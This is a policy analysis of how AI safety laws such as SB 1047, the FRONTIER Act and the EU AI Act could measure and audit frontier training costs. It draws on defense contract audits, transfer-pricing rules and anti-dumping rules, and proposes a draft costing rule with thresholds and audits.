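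Commerce has a special rule for a "major input" that a producer buys from an affiliate that makes it. It normally uses the highest of three figures: the price the producer paid, the usual market price, and the affiliate's cost of producing the input. The statute allows Commerce to use the production cost when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the reported value is below that cost. No fixed percentage makes an input "major", but computing would surely qualify in a training run.

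Suppose the sister company charges the example developer $1.50 per chip-hour. The different rules would give these results:

| Rule | Price used | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the invoice | $1.50 | $64.8 million |
| Defense contracts: the affiliate's cost, with the capital charge | $1.90 | $82.0 million |
| Tax: comparable profits of 12% | $2.31 | $99.9 million |
| Anti-dumping: the highest of price, market and cost | $3.00 | $129.6 million |

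The anti-dumping rule best suits a regulator worried about understatement. The group gains nothing by lowering its internal price, because the market price then applies. It also gains little by assuming a longer life for its chips, because the cost figure matters only when it is the highest of the three.

However, the rule can be too harsh. If market rent fell to $2.00 per chip-hour, the run would cost $86.4 million at market prices. But the affiliate's cost, calculated with a three-year chip life and the capital charge, would be $102.5 million, and the developer would exceed the threshold because the affiliate had bought chips at a bad time. The invoice can also overstate the cost. A group that charged $3.50 per chip-hour to move profit abroad would report a $151.2 million run for computing that anyone else could rent for $129.6 million.

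An AI law could avoid both problems by using the official market rate whenever there is one, and ignoring the internal price and the affiliate's cost. It would need those two figures only for chips that nobody rents out and that the regulator can't reliably compare with a rented chip. For those chips, a sensible minimum would be the higher of the internal price and the affiliate's full cost of ownership, including a share of the cost of designing the chip.

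## Records, audits and penalties

An official price for computing settles many arguments, but a regulator still needs to know how many chip-hours a developer used and who supplied them. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act left that count to the developer. Defense contractors and multinational companies also calculate their own figures, but they must keep records that let the government repeat the calculation.

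### How a defense contractor reports its costs

Before work starts, a large contractor files a disclosure statement that describes its costing methods, including which costs it charges directly to a contract, how it divides shared costs and how it depreciates equipment. It must then follow those methods. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA), which audits contractors for the Pentagon, reviews whether the statement is adequate and whether the contractor keeps to it. If the developer in the example had filed a statement that gave its chips a four-year life, it could not have switched to six years when the run's cost came in near the threshold.

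After each financial year, a contractor whose payment depends on its actual costs submits a list of those costs for every such contract. A vice president, a chief financial officer or someone more senior signs a certificate that the government allows the shared costs on the list. The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) has 60 days to decide whether the submission is adequate, and normally a year from receiving an adequate one to issue its findings, according to *Defense Contract Audit Agency* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office.

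Auditors can examine the accounts, records and computer systems behind the figures. Many auditors work on contractors' premises, where the agency had about 130 of its 220 or so offices, according to DCAA's *Report to Congress on FY 2024 Activities* (2025).

Under a 1962 law still widely known as the Truth in Negotiations Act, a contractor that negotiates a large contract without competition also has to give the government its cost and pricing data and certify that they are accurate, complete and current. If false data raised the price, the government can recover the difference even when the mistake was honest. A contractor that knew the data were false can also face a fraud case.

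A developer that understates the cost of a training run takes no money from the government, so it has nothing to repay. The closest substitute for repayment is to correct the figure and treat the developer's duties as having begun when they should have.

Fewer contracts now come under these rules. The contract size at which the Cost Accounting Standards apply to a company has risen from $7.5 million to $35 million, according to Reynolds (2026), in *DCAA Annual Report to Congress*. Congress also raised the size at which companies must submit certified pricing data, from $2.5 million to $10 million. From 2028, DCAA may no longer serve on the board that writes the standards. The government began rewriting the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation in 2025, and DCAA has removed steps from its yearly cost audits, cutting the hours they take by 25%, according to DCAA's *FY 2025 Management Discussion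 and Analysis*. A $129.6 million training run would still be far above both new thresholds, so an AI law could copy the old procedure without burdening small companies.

### What the auditors find

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, DCAA examined $788.4 billion of contract costs and questioned $18.8 billion. The results vary widely by type of audit:

| Type of audit | Examined, 2025 | Questioned, 2025 | Share of objections upheld, 2024 | Average length, 2024 |
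|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices proposed before a contract | $174 billion | $10 billion | 57.9% | 96 days |
| Yearly costs already incurred | $300 billion | $1 billion | 31.4% | 204 days |
| Accounting systems, standards and pricing data | $197 billion | $3.7 billion | 53.2% | 291 days |
| Claims and canceled contracts | $113 billion | $3.4 billion | 45.4% | 175 days |

The 2025 amounts are rounded figures from a DCAA fact sheet, and the other columns come from the agency's 2024 report. Some figures for accounting systems are estimates. The officials who manage the contracts decide which objections to uphold, sometimes years after the audit, so the percentages mostly reflect older audits. For yearly costs, the share upheld rose to 42.6% in 2025, according to Reynolds.

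Yearly cost audits most closely resemble checking a finished training run, and auditors questioned only about 0.3% of the money in those audits. That could mean contractors report honestly or auditors miss a lot. The agency's figures on voluntary deletions favor the first explanation. In 2024 contractors withdrew $4.2 billion of costs from 1,229 submissions, more than five times the yearly costs that auditors formally questioned that year. Some withdrew costs after an auditor objected, and others did so because they expected an audit. DCAA has an interest in crediting its audits for this, but the amount is large enough to suggest that the prospect of an audit changes what companies claim.

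The agency hasn't always kept up with its audits. At the end of fiscal 2011 it had a backlog of more than 20,000 yearly cost audits, some for submissions from 1996. It missed a 2016 deadline for clearing the backlog but had largely cleared it by late 2018. Its officials mostly credit sampling. According to GAO, they sort submissions by risk and size, then audit every high-risk submission over $1 billion but only between 0.5% and 10% of low-risk ones under $100 million. In 2024 the agency issued 530 full reports on yearly costs and 3,058 short memos, and the full reports covered about three quarters of the money.

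An AI regulator would have far fewer companies to check and could audit every one near a threshold. Its main risk would be delay. Of the 19 yearly cost audits overdue in 2024, 15 involved a single contractor whose litigation had delayed them, and some of that contractor's submissions dated from 2012.

### Raytheon and TransDigm

The missile maker Raytheon agreed in 2024 to pay more than $950 million to settle several federal cases, some of which concerned export controls and bribery in Qatar. The largest civil settlement was $428 million for knowingly failing to give the Pentagon truthful cost and pricing data on many contracts between 2009 and 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Raytheon Company to Pay Over $950M in Connection with Defective Pricing*. Raytheon admitted that it had misrepresented its labor and material costs, earned more profit than it had negotiated, and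 billed the same costs twice on one contract.

A related criminal case covered two contracts, one for Patriot systems and one for operating a radar. Raytheon employees had given false information that raised the prices by more than $111 million. The company agreed to repay that sum, which also counted toward the civil settlement, and to pay a criminal penalty of $146.8 million. It had to accept an independent monitor for three years.

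The civil settlement resolved a lawsuit by a former employee, Karen Atesoglu, who received $4.2 million. The False Claims Act lets private individuals sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. The Act punishes people who cheat the government out of money, so it would probably not cover a developer that understated a training run to avoid publishing a safety plan. An AI law would need its own protection for people who report false figures. California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers, but its main provisions cover employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which would probably exclude an accountant who noticed 10 million missing chip-hours.

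TransDigm, a maker of aircraft parts, caused a different problem by withholding its data. In a 2019 review of 47 parts, the Pentagon's inspector general found $16.1 million of excess profit on 46 of them. Officials had asked for cost data on 16 of the parts, but TransDigm supplied it for only one. Most of the contracts were too small for the law to require certified data, so the company was free to refuse. TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million, but a second review in 2021 found at least $20.8 million of excess profit on 105 parts.

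A cost threshold has the same problem. If developers have to supply figures only once they are above $100 million, a regulator has no figures to check a developer's claim that it is below that amount. Starting the reporting duty well below the threshold for the heavier duties would fix this. For example, a developer might have to report the chip-hours of any run costing more than $50 million but owe a safety plan only above $100 million.

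### Tax records and advance agreements

Tax law relies more on penalties than on regular audits. When related companies trade with each other, US law adds a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax if the price they used was at most half the correct one or at least double it. The same penalty applies if the IRS corrects the company's income by more than $5 million or 10% of its revenue, whichever is less. The rate rises to 40% if the price was at most a quarter of the correct one or at least four times it, or if the correction exceeds $20 million or 20% of revenue, whichever is less.

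A company can avoid the penalties that depend on the size of the correction if it chose its pricing method reasonably and wrote down why. The documents have to exist when it files its tax return, so an explanation written after an audit begins gives no protection. The company also has to hand over the documents within 30 days of a request. This rule produces good records with little work for the government, which only has to read them if it doubts the price.

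Suppose the sister company in the example charges $1.76 per chip-hour and the IRS establishes that the correct price was $3.00. The price charged is more than half the correct price, but the correction of about $53.7 million exceeds $20 million, so the 40% rate would apply to any unpaid tax unless the group had its documents ready.

A safety law could not copy the percentages directly, because the size of an error matters less than whether it puts the reported cost below the threshold. If the threshold is $100 million, a developer that reports $97 million instead of $101 million avoids every duty with an error of only 4%. One that reports $800 million instead of $1.6 billion for a single model still has the same duties. The penalty should therefore be highest when a wrong figure removes a duty, and lower when the developer can produce an honest calculation that it made at the time.

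Companies can also settle the method beforehand through an advance pricing agreement, in which a company and the IRS agree on how the company will price certain transactions with related companies over several years. Many of these agreements also include a foreign tax authority, so that both countries accept the same price. Congress requires the IRS to report on the program every year, and the report in the *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2026) covers 2025.

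| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New requests | 169 | 178 |
| Agreements completed | 142 | 110 |
| Requests waiting at year-end | 560 | 622 |
| Median time to complete | 33.5 months | 41.6 months |
| Staff at year-end | 126 | 108 |

These figures are from EY's *Annual APA report for 2025 indicates significant APA demand* (2026), except the 2024 waiting list, which is calculated from the increase EY reports. The drop in completed agreements followed cuts and departures at the IRS, according to Bloomberg Government's *IRS Advance Pricing Agreement Backlog Grew After Departures* (2026). At the 2025 pace, the IRS would need more than five years to clear the requests it already has.

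Negotiating with a foreign government explains only part of the delay, since agreements with the IRS alone also took about 40 months. A developer that asked for such an agreement today would wait about three and a half years at the median pace. By then, chips it bought today and depreciated over four years would have lost almost all their book value.

Most of the negotiations end with the same method. According to EY, companies used the comparable profits method or its international equivalent in 86% of cases involving goods or intellectual property and in 83% of agreements on services. A regulator that expects to give nearly everyone the same answer can publish it instead of negotiating with each company.

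### What AI laws require

The FRONTIER Act relies on spending to decide who has the heavier duties, but contains almost none of this machinery for checking it.

| | Defense contracts | Prices between related companies | FRONTIER Act's spending test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method fixed beforehand | disclosure statement | advance agreement, if the company wants one | no |
| Regular report of the figure | yearly submission | yearly tax return | no |
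| Signed by the company | yes | yes | no |
| Who checks | DCAA, or private firms it hires | IRS | nobody by default |
| Result of a false figure | repayment, possible fraud case | more tax, possible penalty | no separate penalty |

The bill requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks only whether the developer follows its own safety framework. The auditor can see any records "reasonably necessary" for that work, which would rarely include chip invoices.

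Under the US House of Representatives bill, large frontier developers must also register with the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by filing a "disclosure statement", which is very different from the statement of the same name that defense contractors file. It lists the company's names, offices, contacts and main owners, but not its spending or how it calculated that spending. The list of owners could help a regulator identify related companies. A privately held developer has to name everyone with a stake of 5% or more, including former owners from the past five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, it has to name only owners of 50% or more, so a cloud company with a 27% stake would not appear.

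A developer that puts its own spending at $950 million doesn't have to register. It still has to publish a report on each new frontier model. The bill forbids knowingly false statements in that report but doesn't require it to cover spending.

A developer that gets its total wrong could face large penalties. If it should have published a safety framework and didn't, it could owe up to $1 million a day, or $365 million after a year. Failing to register would add $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million after a year. But to collect either sum, the Attorney General or a participating state would presumably have to prove that the developer had spent at least $1 billion in the relevant 36 months. The bill requires developers to keep safety audit reports for at least five years but doesn't require them to keep cost records.

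Congress could fix most of this by requiring every company above the bill's compute threshold, whatever it spends, to report its 36-month spending once a year, with a description of its methods and its chief financial officer's signature. As written, the bill lets the Under Secretary set formats only for reports it already requires, so a new spending report would probably need an amendment.

The EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations or learning that it will. The developer also has to document how much computing power and time it used for training. The Commission can demand documents and can fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. It could use those powers to ask for training costs, though the Act doesn't require developers to report them routinely.

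### Who does the audit

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its auditor for the annual framework audit. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These limits help, but an auditor still has a reason to please a client that can replace it next year. The Under Secretary licenses the organizations that very large developers have to use, and can revoke a license if an organization loses its independence from the industry.

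The Defense Contract Audit Agency (DCAA) uses government employees for most of its audits, so the auditors don't work for the company they are checking. Since 2019, it has also hired private accounting firms for some yearly cost audits. These firms work for the government too, and by law they must be free of conflicts of interest. They completed 485 of 2,408 yearly cost audits (20%) from fiscal 2020 to 2023, according to the Government Accountability Office.

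The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) found that 11 of the 16 audits by private firms it examined had not met auditing standards. It had picked audits that covered a lot of money and questioned little of it, so the failure rate for all private audits may be lower. The Defense Contract Audit Agency disagreed with the inspector general's recommendations and said the audits had enough evidence. The agency's own reviewers had checked 57 private audits in GAO's sample and found that each met at least 96% of its requirements, but many of those requirements were clerical, such as marking documents correctly. A regulator that hires private auditors should repeat some of their calculations, because a checklist won't reveal whether they counted the right chip-hours.

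### Trade secrets and records held by others

Training costs are commercially sensitive. A rival that knew a developer's chip-hours and the speed of its chips could estimate how much computing went into a model, and the price per chip-hour would reveal the terms of the developer's cloud contract. A regulator could keep both figures confidential and publish only whether the developer is above the threshold.

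The rules for private defense auditors are a good starting point for auditing training costs. The firms sign nondisclosure agreements where appropriate and may use a contractor's data only for the audit, not to compete for other work. Their working papers become the Pentagon's property, so officials can check the calculations later. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, lets a developer restrict its framework auditor's note-taking and stop the auditor from copying or removing documents. Those limits may be sensible for information that would help someone steal a model, but they would make a cost audit hard to repeat.

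The bill exempts the assessments of very large developers from public records requests. The exemption doesn't cover reports in the section on transparency, where a spending report would most naturally go. General law already protects confidential business information, but a specific exemption would avoid arguments about whether a spending total is confidential.

A developer that rents its chips may not hold all the records an auditor needs, such as the cloud company's log of which machines it supplied. The simplest solution is to require developers to include a right of audit in their cloud contracts. SB 1047 would instead have required cloud companies that operate large clusters to identify customers that rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to keep records of those checks for seven years.

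Records held in another country are harder to obtain, because a foreign affiliate can say that local law or its own directors forbid it to hand them over. Under US tax law, if a company fails to produce foreign documents after a formal request from the IRS, a court can bar it from later using them in its defense. If an American company with a large foreign owner won't help the IRS obtain records from that owner's group, the IRS can set certain deductions and costs itself, using whatever information it has. In the example, if the developer refused to produce its Irish affiliate's logs, a court applying a rule similar to the first could bar it from later using them to show that the run took only 30 million chip-hours.

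The tax rules work because a company that controls the records bears the consequences when they are missing. In a suit under the FRONTIER Act, missing records would normally weaken the government's case. The bill doesn't assign a burden of proof for spending totals. In hearings on emergency orders to restrict a model, it makes the Secretary of Commerce justify the order. That is reasonable when the government wants to stop a company from using its own model, but it would be less reasonable for a spending total, because the developer has the invoices and scheduler records and the government has neither. A fairer rule would require the regulator to show that a developer probably exceeded the threshold, for example from its chip purchases or electricity use, and then require the developer to prove any lower figure.

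### What the checking would cost

The best-known estimate of what defense contractors pay for compliance dates from 1994. The accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand and the consultancy TASC identified more than 120 government requirements that, according to the contractors they surveyed, added 18% to the prices the Pentagon paid. Many of these requirements had nothing to do with cost records, and contractors that wanted fewer rules had a reason to give high figures. The estimate is therefore a poor guide to what it would cost to comply with a rule on training costs.

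The government's spending on audits is easier to measure. DCAA had $707.9 million of funding in fiscal 2025, or about nine cents for every $100 of costs it examined. DCAA estimates that it saves several dollars for each dollar it spends, but according to Reynolds, yearly cost audits returned only $1.80 per dollar in 2025. Those audits cost about $241 million in fiscal 2024, or $455,000 for each of the 530 full reports. That figure is too high because the same money also paid for the memos. Even at $455,000, auditing the example run would cost the regulator about 0.35% of the run's market-price cost.

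The developer would pay more than that if it had to document its actual costs. If that took three accountants and two engineers a full year, the bill would be $1.65 million, or 1.3% of the cost of the run, at the $330,000 per person that Cottier and colleagues assumed for research staff. A market-price rule would require much less work, because the developer would have to document its chip-hours but not the life of its chips, its shared costs or the terms of its cloud deals.

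## Measuring computation, revenue or company-wide spending instead

A cost audit is worth paying for only if the cost of a run separates the developers that need a safety plan from those that don't. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that no measure of a single model does this well. Its best example is o1, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering and released in September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto. The much smaller o1-mini beat many larger models at math and coding, and almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

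Models like these also do better when they have longer to think, and the developer pays for that computing when it runs the model, not when it trains it. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, similarly reports that raising the limit on AI agents' computing changes how difficult a task they can solve. Other dangers don't come from any one model. A developer might run hundreds of cheap models together, or fail to guard an algorithm that a foreign government could steal and use.

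A count of operations is objective, and a developer can estimate it before training starts, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI. But it measures risk only indirectly, because computing is a proxy for ability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A dollar threshold adds another step, because the price of computing also changes. Testing models directly for dangerous abilities would avoid these steps, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would give developers a reason not to look for such abilities.

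*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using a compute threshold only as a first filter, to identify models for regulators to examine more closely. A cost threshold could be used the same way. The filter doesn't have to be very accurate if the first duty it triggers is only to notify the regulator.

### Both thresholds or either one

The version of SB 1047 that California's Senate passed in May 2024 had no cost threshold. According to the institute's analysis, it covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much computation. The second test was meant to account for better algorithms, which get more performance from the same amount of computation. The State Assembly later replaced that test with a $100 million cost threshold and required a model to exceed both 10^26 operations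 and $100 million.

The performance test could only bring more models under the law. The cost test could only exempt models, and at first it would have exempted none, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at the time. It would have exempted some as computing prices fell.

At the example's prices, $100 million buys about 1.08 × 10^26 operations. If computing per dollar grows by 38% a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues used for new chips, the same sum will buy 5.4 × 10^26 after five years. A law that covers only runs above both $100 million and 10^26 operations would then exempt every run up to 5.4 × 10^26. If passing either threshold were enough, the law would still cover every run above 10^26, but a run of that size would cost only about $18.5 million.

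| Run | Operations | Market-price cost | Both figures required | Either figure enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example run | 1.4 × 10^26 | $129.6 million | covered | covered |
| The same run on chips twice as fast, at the same rent | 1.4 × 10^26 | $64.8 million | exempt | covered |
| Mostly reinforcement learning, at half the example's speed | 0.6 × 10^26 | $111.1 million | exempt | covered |
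| Half the example run | 0.7 × 10^26 | $64.8 million | exempt | exempt |

Casper, Bailey and Schreier want the two thresholds to be independent, which protects the law against a mistake or a trick in one of the figures. If the developer in the example found a price index that put its cost at $99 million, it would escape a law that requires meeting both thresholds. Independent thresholds would still cover it because it used 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

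The drawback is that the law covers more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Independent thresholds therefore depend on regular updates, another of the three researchers' principles, but legislatures are not good at updating laws regularly.

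### Spending by the whole company

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on company-wide spending. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced, general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this to financial regulation, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the size of the institution. They estimate that five to ten American companies are at the frontier, and expect that group to change more slowly than the models it produces.

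Supporters of the FRONTIER Act make a similar case. In the Office of Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the cosponsor Scott Franklin says that tying the rules to large research investments leaves smaller companies free to build new technology. Ball's later draft and the FRONTIER Act both keep the $1 billion figure, but they count it differently:

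| | Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample | Ball's later draft | FRONTIER Act, lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | last calendar year, or this year's plans | last 36 months | last 36 months |
| Spending counted | money spent on advanced AI research and development | expenditures recognized under US accounting rules and mainly for frontier AI research | amounts paid or incurred for AI development, however the company books them |
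| General overhead | not mentioned | excluded | only what is attributable to development |
| Affiliates | not mentioned | included if under common control | included |
| Revenue also needed | no | no | more than $50 million |

The longer period makes the later tests much easier to meet. A company that spends $400 million every year would never meet the first test, but would reach $1 billion under the other two after 30 months. The first test can apply sooner because it includes planned spending, but a regulator could check that spending only against the company's internal budgets.

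Ball's draft is less clear than the FRONTIER Act about how to count hardware. Suppose a company buys the example's $1 billion cluster for frontier research. The FRONTIER Act would seem to count the full price at once. Under the draft, "GAAP-recognized expenditures" (GAAP is the set of US accounting rules) could mean either the purchase itself or the yearly depreciation expense. Depreciation would add only $750 million over 36 months if the company spreads the price over four years, and $500 million if it spreads the price over six. An advantage of the draft is that outside auditors already check these figures, but the company chooses the number of years over which it depreciates the chips.

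Counting a whole company's development spending avoids many of the disputes about single runs. Nobody has to decide which job was the final run, whether a discarded branch belongs to the finished model, or how to divide a cluster's cost among three models, because it all counts as development. A developer also gains nothing by splitting one product into four specialist models.

Computing used for development is becoming harder to separate from computing used to serve customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes AI systems that increasingly help to build their successors. When a developer runs its coding model for its own engineers, the chips are being used for research, but they may do the same work for customers an hour later. Anthropic has begun reporting how it allocates its computing and plans to let outside evaluators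 monitor the figures, which suggests that a developer can at least keep the necessary records.

Discounts and free credits remain a problem, since all three tests start from what the company spent. Affiliates matter more than before, because omitting one subsidiary can remove the cost of a whole cluster from the total.

For the largest developers, most of this hardly matters. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If only a fifth of that went to development, development spending in that quarter alone would exceed the $1 billion threshold. Understating the total also makes less difference when spending grows fast. If a developer's spending quadruples every year and it leaves out half, it reaches the threshold only about six months late. A company that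 steadily spends $400 million a year has far more to gain, because leaving out a fifth would keep its 36-month total at $960 million.

Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the objection that companies would split their spending among several entities. They reply that courts can already treat related companies as one, for example in bankruptcy, labor and banking law, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. This is a good answer to sham subsidiaries, but it doesn't help with a genuine discount from an unrelated cloud company, or with a large investor that may or may not control the developer.

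Ball and Ramakrishnan found it harder to answer the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies far behind the frontier. The Chinese developer MiniMax spent about $190 million on staff and research computing in the first three quarters of 2025. At that rate, it would spend about $760 million in 36 months and stay below all three thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-level rules might not be enough if dangerous abilities spread this way, but think the largest developers would still need rules of their own.

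### Revenue

California and New York avoided most of these measurements by using revenue to decide which frontier developers are large. Companies already report revenue, and it doesn't depend on how long chips last or who owns them. A company that wants to impress investors has a reason not to understate it. Revenue is also a reasonable guide to whether a developer can afford to comply. New York adopted the same $500 million figure as California, which spared developers a second calculation.

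Measuring revenue also raises a few accounting problems. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company that keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is $600 million if it counts the full price and $480 million if it counts only what it receives. A one-sentence definition can settle which figure to use, whereas the cost of a training run takes longer to define.

The larger problem is which companies it selects. Take three invented developers, with training costs at the example's prices:

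- A start-up has no sales, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, and has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations for $463 million.
- A retailer has $50 billion of revenue and little AI work, but has trained one general-purpose model for its staff with 1.1 × 10^26 operations, for $102 million.
- An efficient laboratory has $2 billion of revenue and spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, but its largest model took only 0.8 × 10^26 operations and cost $74 million.

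| Test | Start-up | Retailer | Efficient laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047: operations and training cost | covered | covered | exempt |
| California and New York now: operations and revenue | exempt | covered | exempt |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier: operations, revenue and spending | exempt | exempt | exempt |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample: spending | covered | exempt | covered |

In the two states, the start-up would have only the lighter duties that apply to frontier developers of any size. Because the revenue test is based on revenue from the preceding calendar year, the start-up could release its first product in January, earn $600 million by December, and avoid the heavier duties until the new year. This is a serious gap, since a company with billions from investors can afford to write a safety plan.

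Covering the retailer is easier to defend. Its revenue comes almost entirely from shops, but it has trained a very large model and can pay for the precautions. A retailer that had trained no such model would be exempt regardless of its revenue, because the compute threshold is applied first.

### Models that took fewer than 10^26 operations

The efficient laboratory resembles a real case. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that McCandlish later clarified that the count includes reinforcement learning and other post-training.

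This is strong evidence against relying on 10^26 alone, but it doesn't make computation irrelevant. The claim covers only "most" models, and a commenter replying to backslashN thought the largest, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more.

A $100 million threshold for the cost of the final run would miss the same models as a threshold of 10^26 operations, which cost about $92.6 million at the example's prices. Including the cost of experiments would help. Cottier and colleagues estimate that all the computing behind a model comes to a median of 2.2 times that of its final run, which would bring the total to $204 million. Company-wide spending covers even more, because it includes the researchers and failed ideas behind a better algorithm.

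But a company's research spending is a poor guide to what it can build by copying others' results. CNAS, an American think tank, once projected that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability would fall about 1,000-fold in five years. At that rate, someone could match the example model five years later for about $130,000, which is below any cost threshold set for today's largest developers.

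Researchers can also measure ability more directly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines models' scores on many tests into a single scale, without assuming that more computing makes a model better. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers pretraining loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. For example, it would miss much of what made o1 better than its predecessors. Neither measure is available until a developer has trained at least part of the model.

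Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower compute threshold of 10^25 operations for models from large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. A draft bill from Anthropic that used the lower figure leaked in October. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes the investor David Sacks, who said that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attacks the same draft as too weak, particularly on blocking dangerous models and overriding state laws.

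Sacks has a point about the number, since 10^25 operations cost about $9.3 million at the example's prices, which many start-ups can afford. At the 38% rate, they would cost less than $2 million in five years. Anthropic also has a point, since a threshold of 10^26 misses models that its own researchers consider frontier models.

A separate test of company size could satisfy both. A law could cover any developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model and has either $500 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. This law would cover all three invented developers and exempt a start-up that spends $30 million a year. It would also cover every bank or supermarket chain that spent $10 million training its own model. A short notice to the regulator would probably be enough for those companies.

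## A costing rule tested on one training run

A law that combines a test of operations with a test of company size can work without measuring the cost of any single run, but a legislature that still wants a dollar threshold for each model needs a rule for calculating that cost. The draft rule below is new, and no legislature has proposed it. It assumes a threshold of $100 million.

| Subject | Draft clause | Reason |
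|---|---|---|
| Counted work | Count every job that contributed parameters to the finished model, discarded branches that started from its saved copies, and the generation of answers or private data for its training. Leave out separate experiments, tests that don't change parameters, salaries, data licenses, and open models that an unrelated party published before the project began. | "Final training run" could let a developer drop the first 50 days of a 90-day job. |
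| Hours | Take chip-hours from scheduler logs that cover every hour the cluster had available. Keep the logs for as long as the model is in use. | Developers name their own jobs. |
| Rate | Each January the regulator publishes one hourly rate for each type of chip, whoever owns it. | The assumed life of the chips moved the example's ownership cost from $49.7 million to $90.8 million. |
| Reductions | Allow none for discounts, credits, shares or prices between related companies. Deduct only hours that the supplier never delivered. | The cash cost of the same run ranged from zero to $129.6 million. |
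| Method | The developer files its counting method before training starts, and keeps to it. | Defense contractors can't change methods when they dislike a result. |
| Yearly statement | The chief financial officer signs a list of training jobs if they cost more than $50 million in total. | A regulator with no figures can't check a claim to be below the threshold. |
| Audit | Fully audit any run that the developer puts at $50 million to $100 million. | Electricity records can expose a run that is missing half its hours, but not one missing 10%. |

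A developer that reports more than $100 million has already accepted the duties, so auditing it would achieve little. Below $50 million, the regulator would rely on checks of electricity and chip purchases. The $50 million limit allows for large errors in these checks. An estimate that was 41% too low, the worst case mentioned earlier, would put a $100 million run at $59 million, which is still above the limit.

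Related companies and formal partners count as one developer, a definition from *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025). If logs are missing, the regulator presumes that the run used every available hour on the cluster unless the developer proves otherwise.

### Safe harbors and presumptions

The draft takes little work to apply because it replaces several investigations with fixed answers. Tax and disaster-relief agencies already do this with safe harbors and presumptions. A safe harbor is a simple method that an agency agrees not to challenge if a company meets the conditions for using it. A presumption is an answer the agency assumes is correct unless the company disproves it.

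The fixed chip rate is similar to a rule used in disaster relief. When a town uses its own machines to clear up after a flood, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) can reimburse it by the hour. FEMA's *2025 Schedule of Equipment Rates* (2025) allows $20.23 an hour for one 30-horsepower air compressor. The rates cover depreciation, overhead, maintenance and fuel, so nobody has to work out what a particular town's compressor cost to own. A town that wants a higher rate must document the basis for it and get FEMA's approval.

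That leaves towns and FEMA to argue about unusual machines and high local costs. An AI regulator would face the opposite argument, because developers would want a lower rate. Under the draft, they can't claim a lower rate for a listed chip, because otherwise every developer with cheap hardware would reopen the question of how long chips last.

The services cost method, a safe harbor in US tax law, lets a company charge related companies for routine services at cost (IRS, 2025). The service must be on an official list of common support work, or be one that unrelated companies typically mark up by no more than 7%. If a payroll department costs $10 million to run, the IRS gives up a claim to perhaps $700,000 of profit, and the company avoids a search for comparable businesses. Most of the saved effort comes from the official list, because a company that relies on the 7% test still has to establish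 the normal markup.

Companies and the IRS can still disagree about which services qualify. A hospital group can use the method for data entry, but a group that sells data entry to customers can't, because the work is central to its business. The IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 202529008* (2025) addressed the eligibility tests. An IRS lawyer's memo, *Chief Counsel Advice 202618011* (Kelley, 2026), addressed how to divide costs among affiliates, which came up during another company's audit. The Treasury also took six years to settle the method, proposing a version in 2003, replacing it in 2006 and publishing the final rules in the Federal Register (2009).

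This safe harbor excludes research, engineering and anything central to the group's success, so a chip company could not use it for a training run. But its rule on dividing shared costs suits the draft's clause on methods. If affiliates share a service and the company reasonably chooses a formula for dividing the cost, the IRS can't replace that formula with its own.

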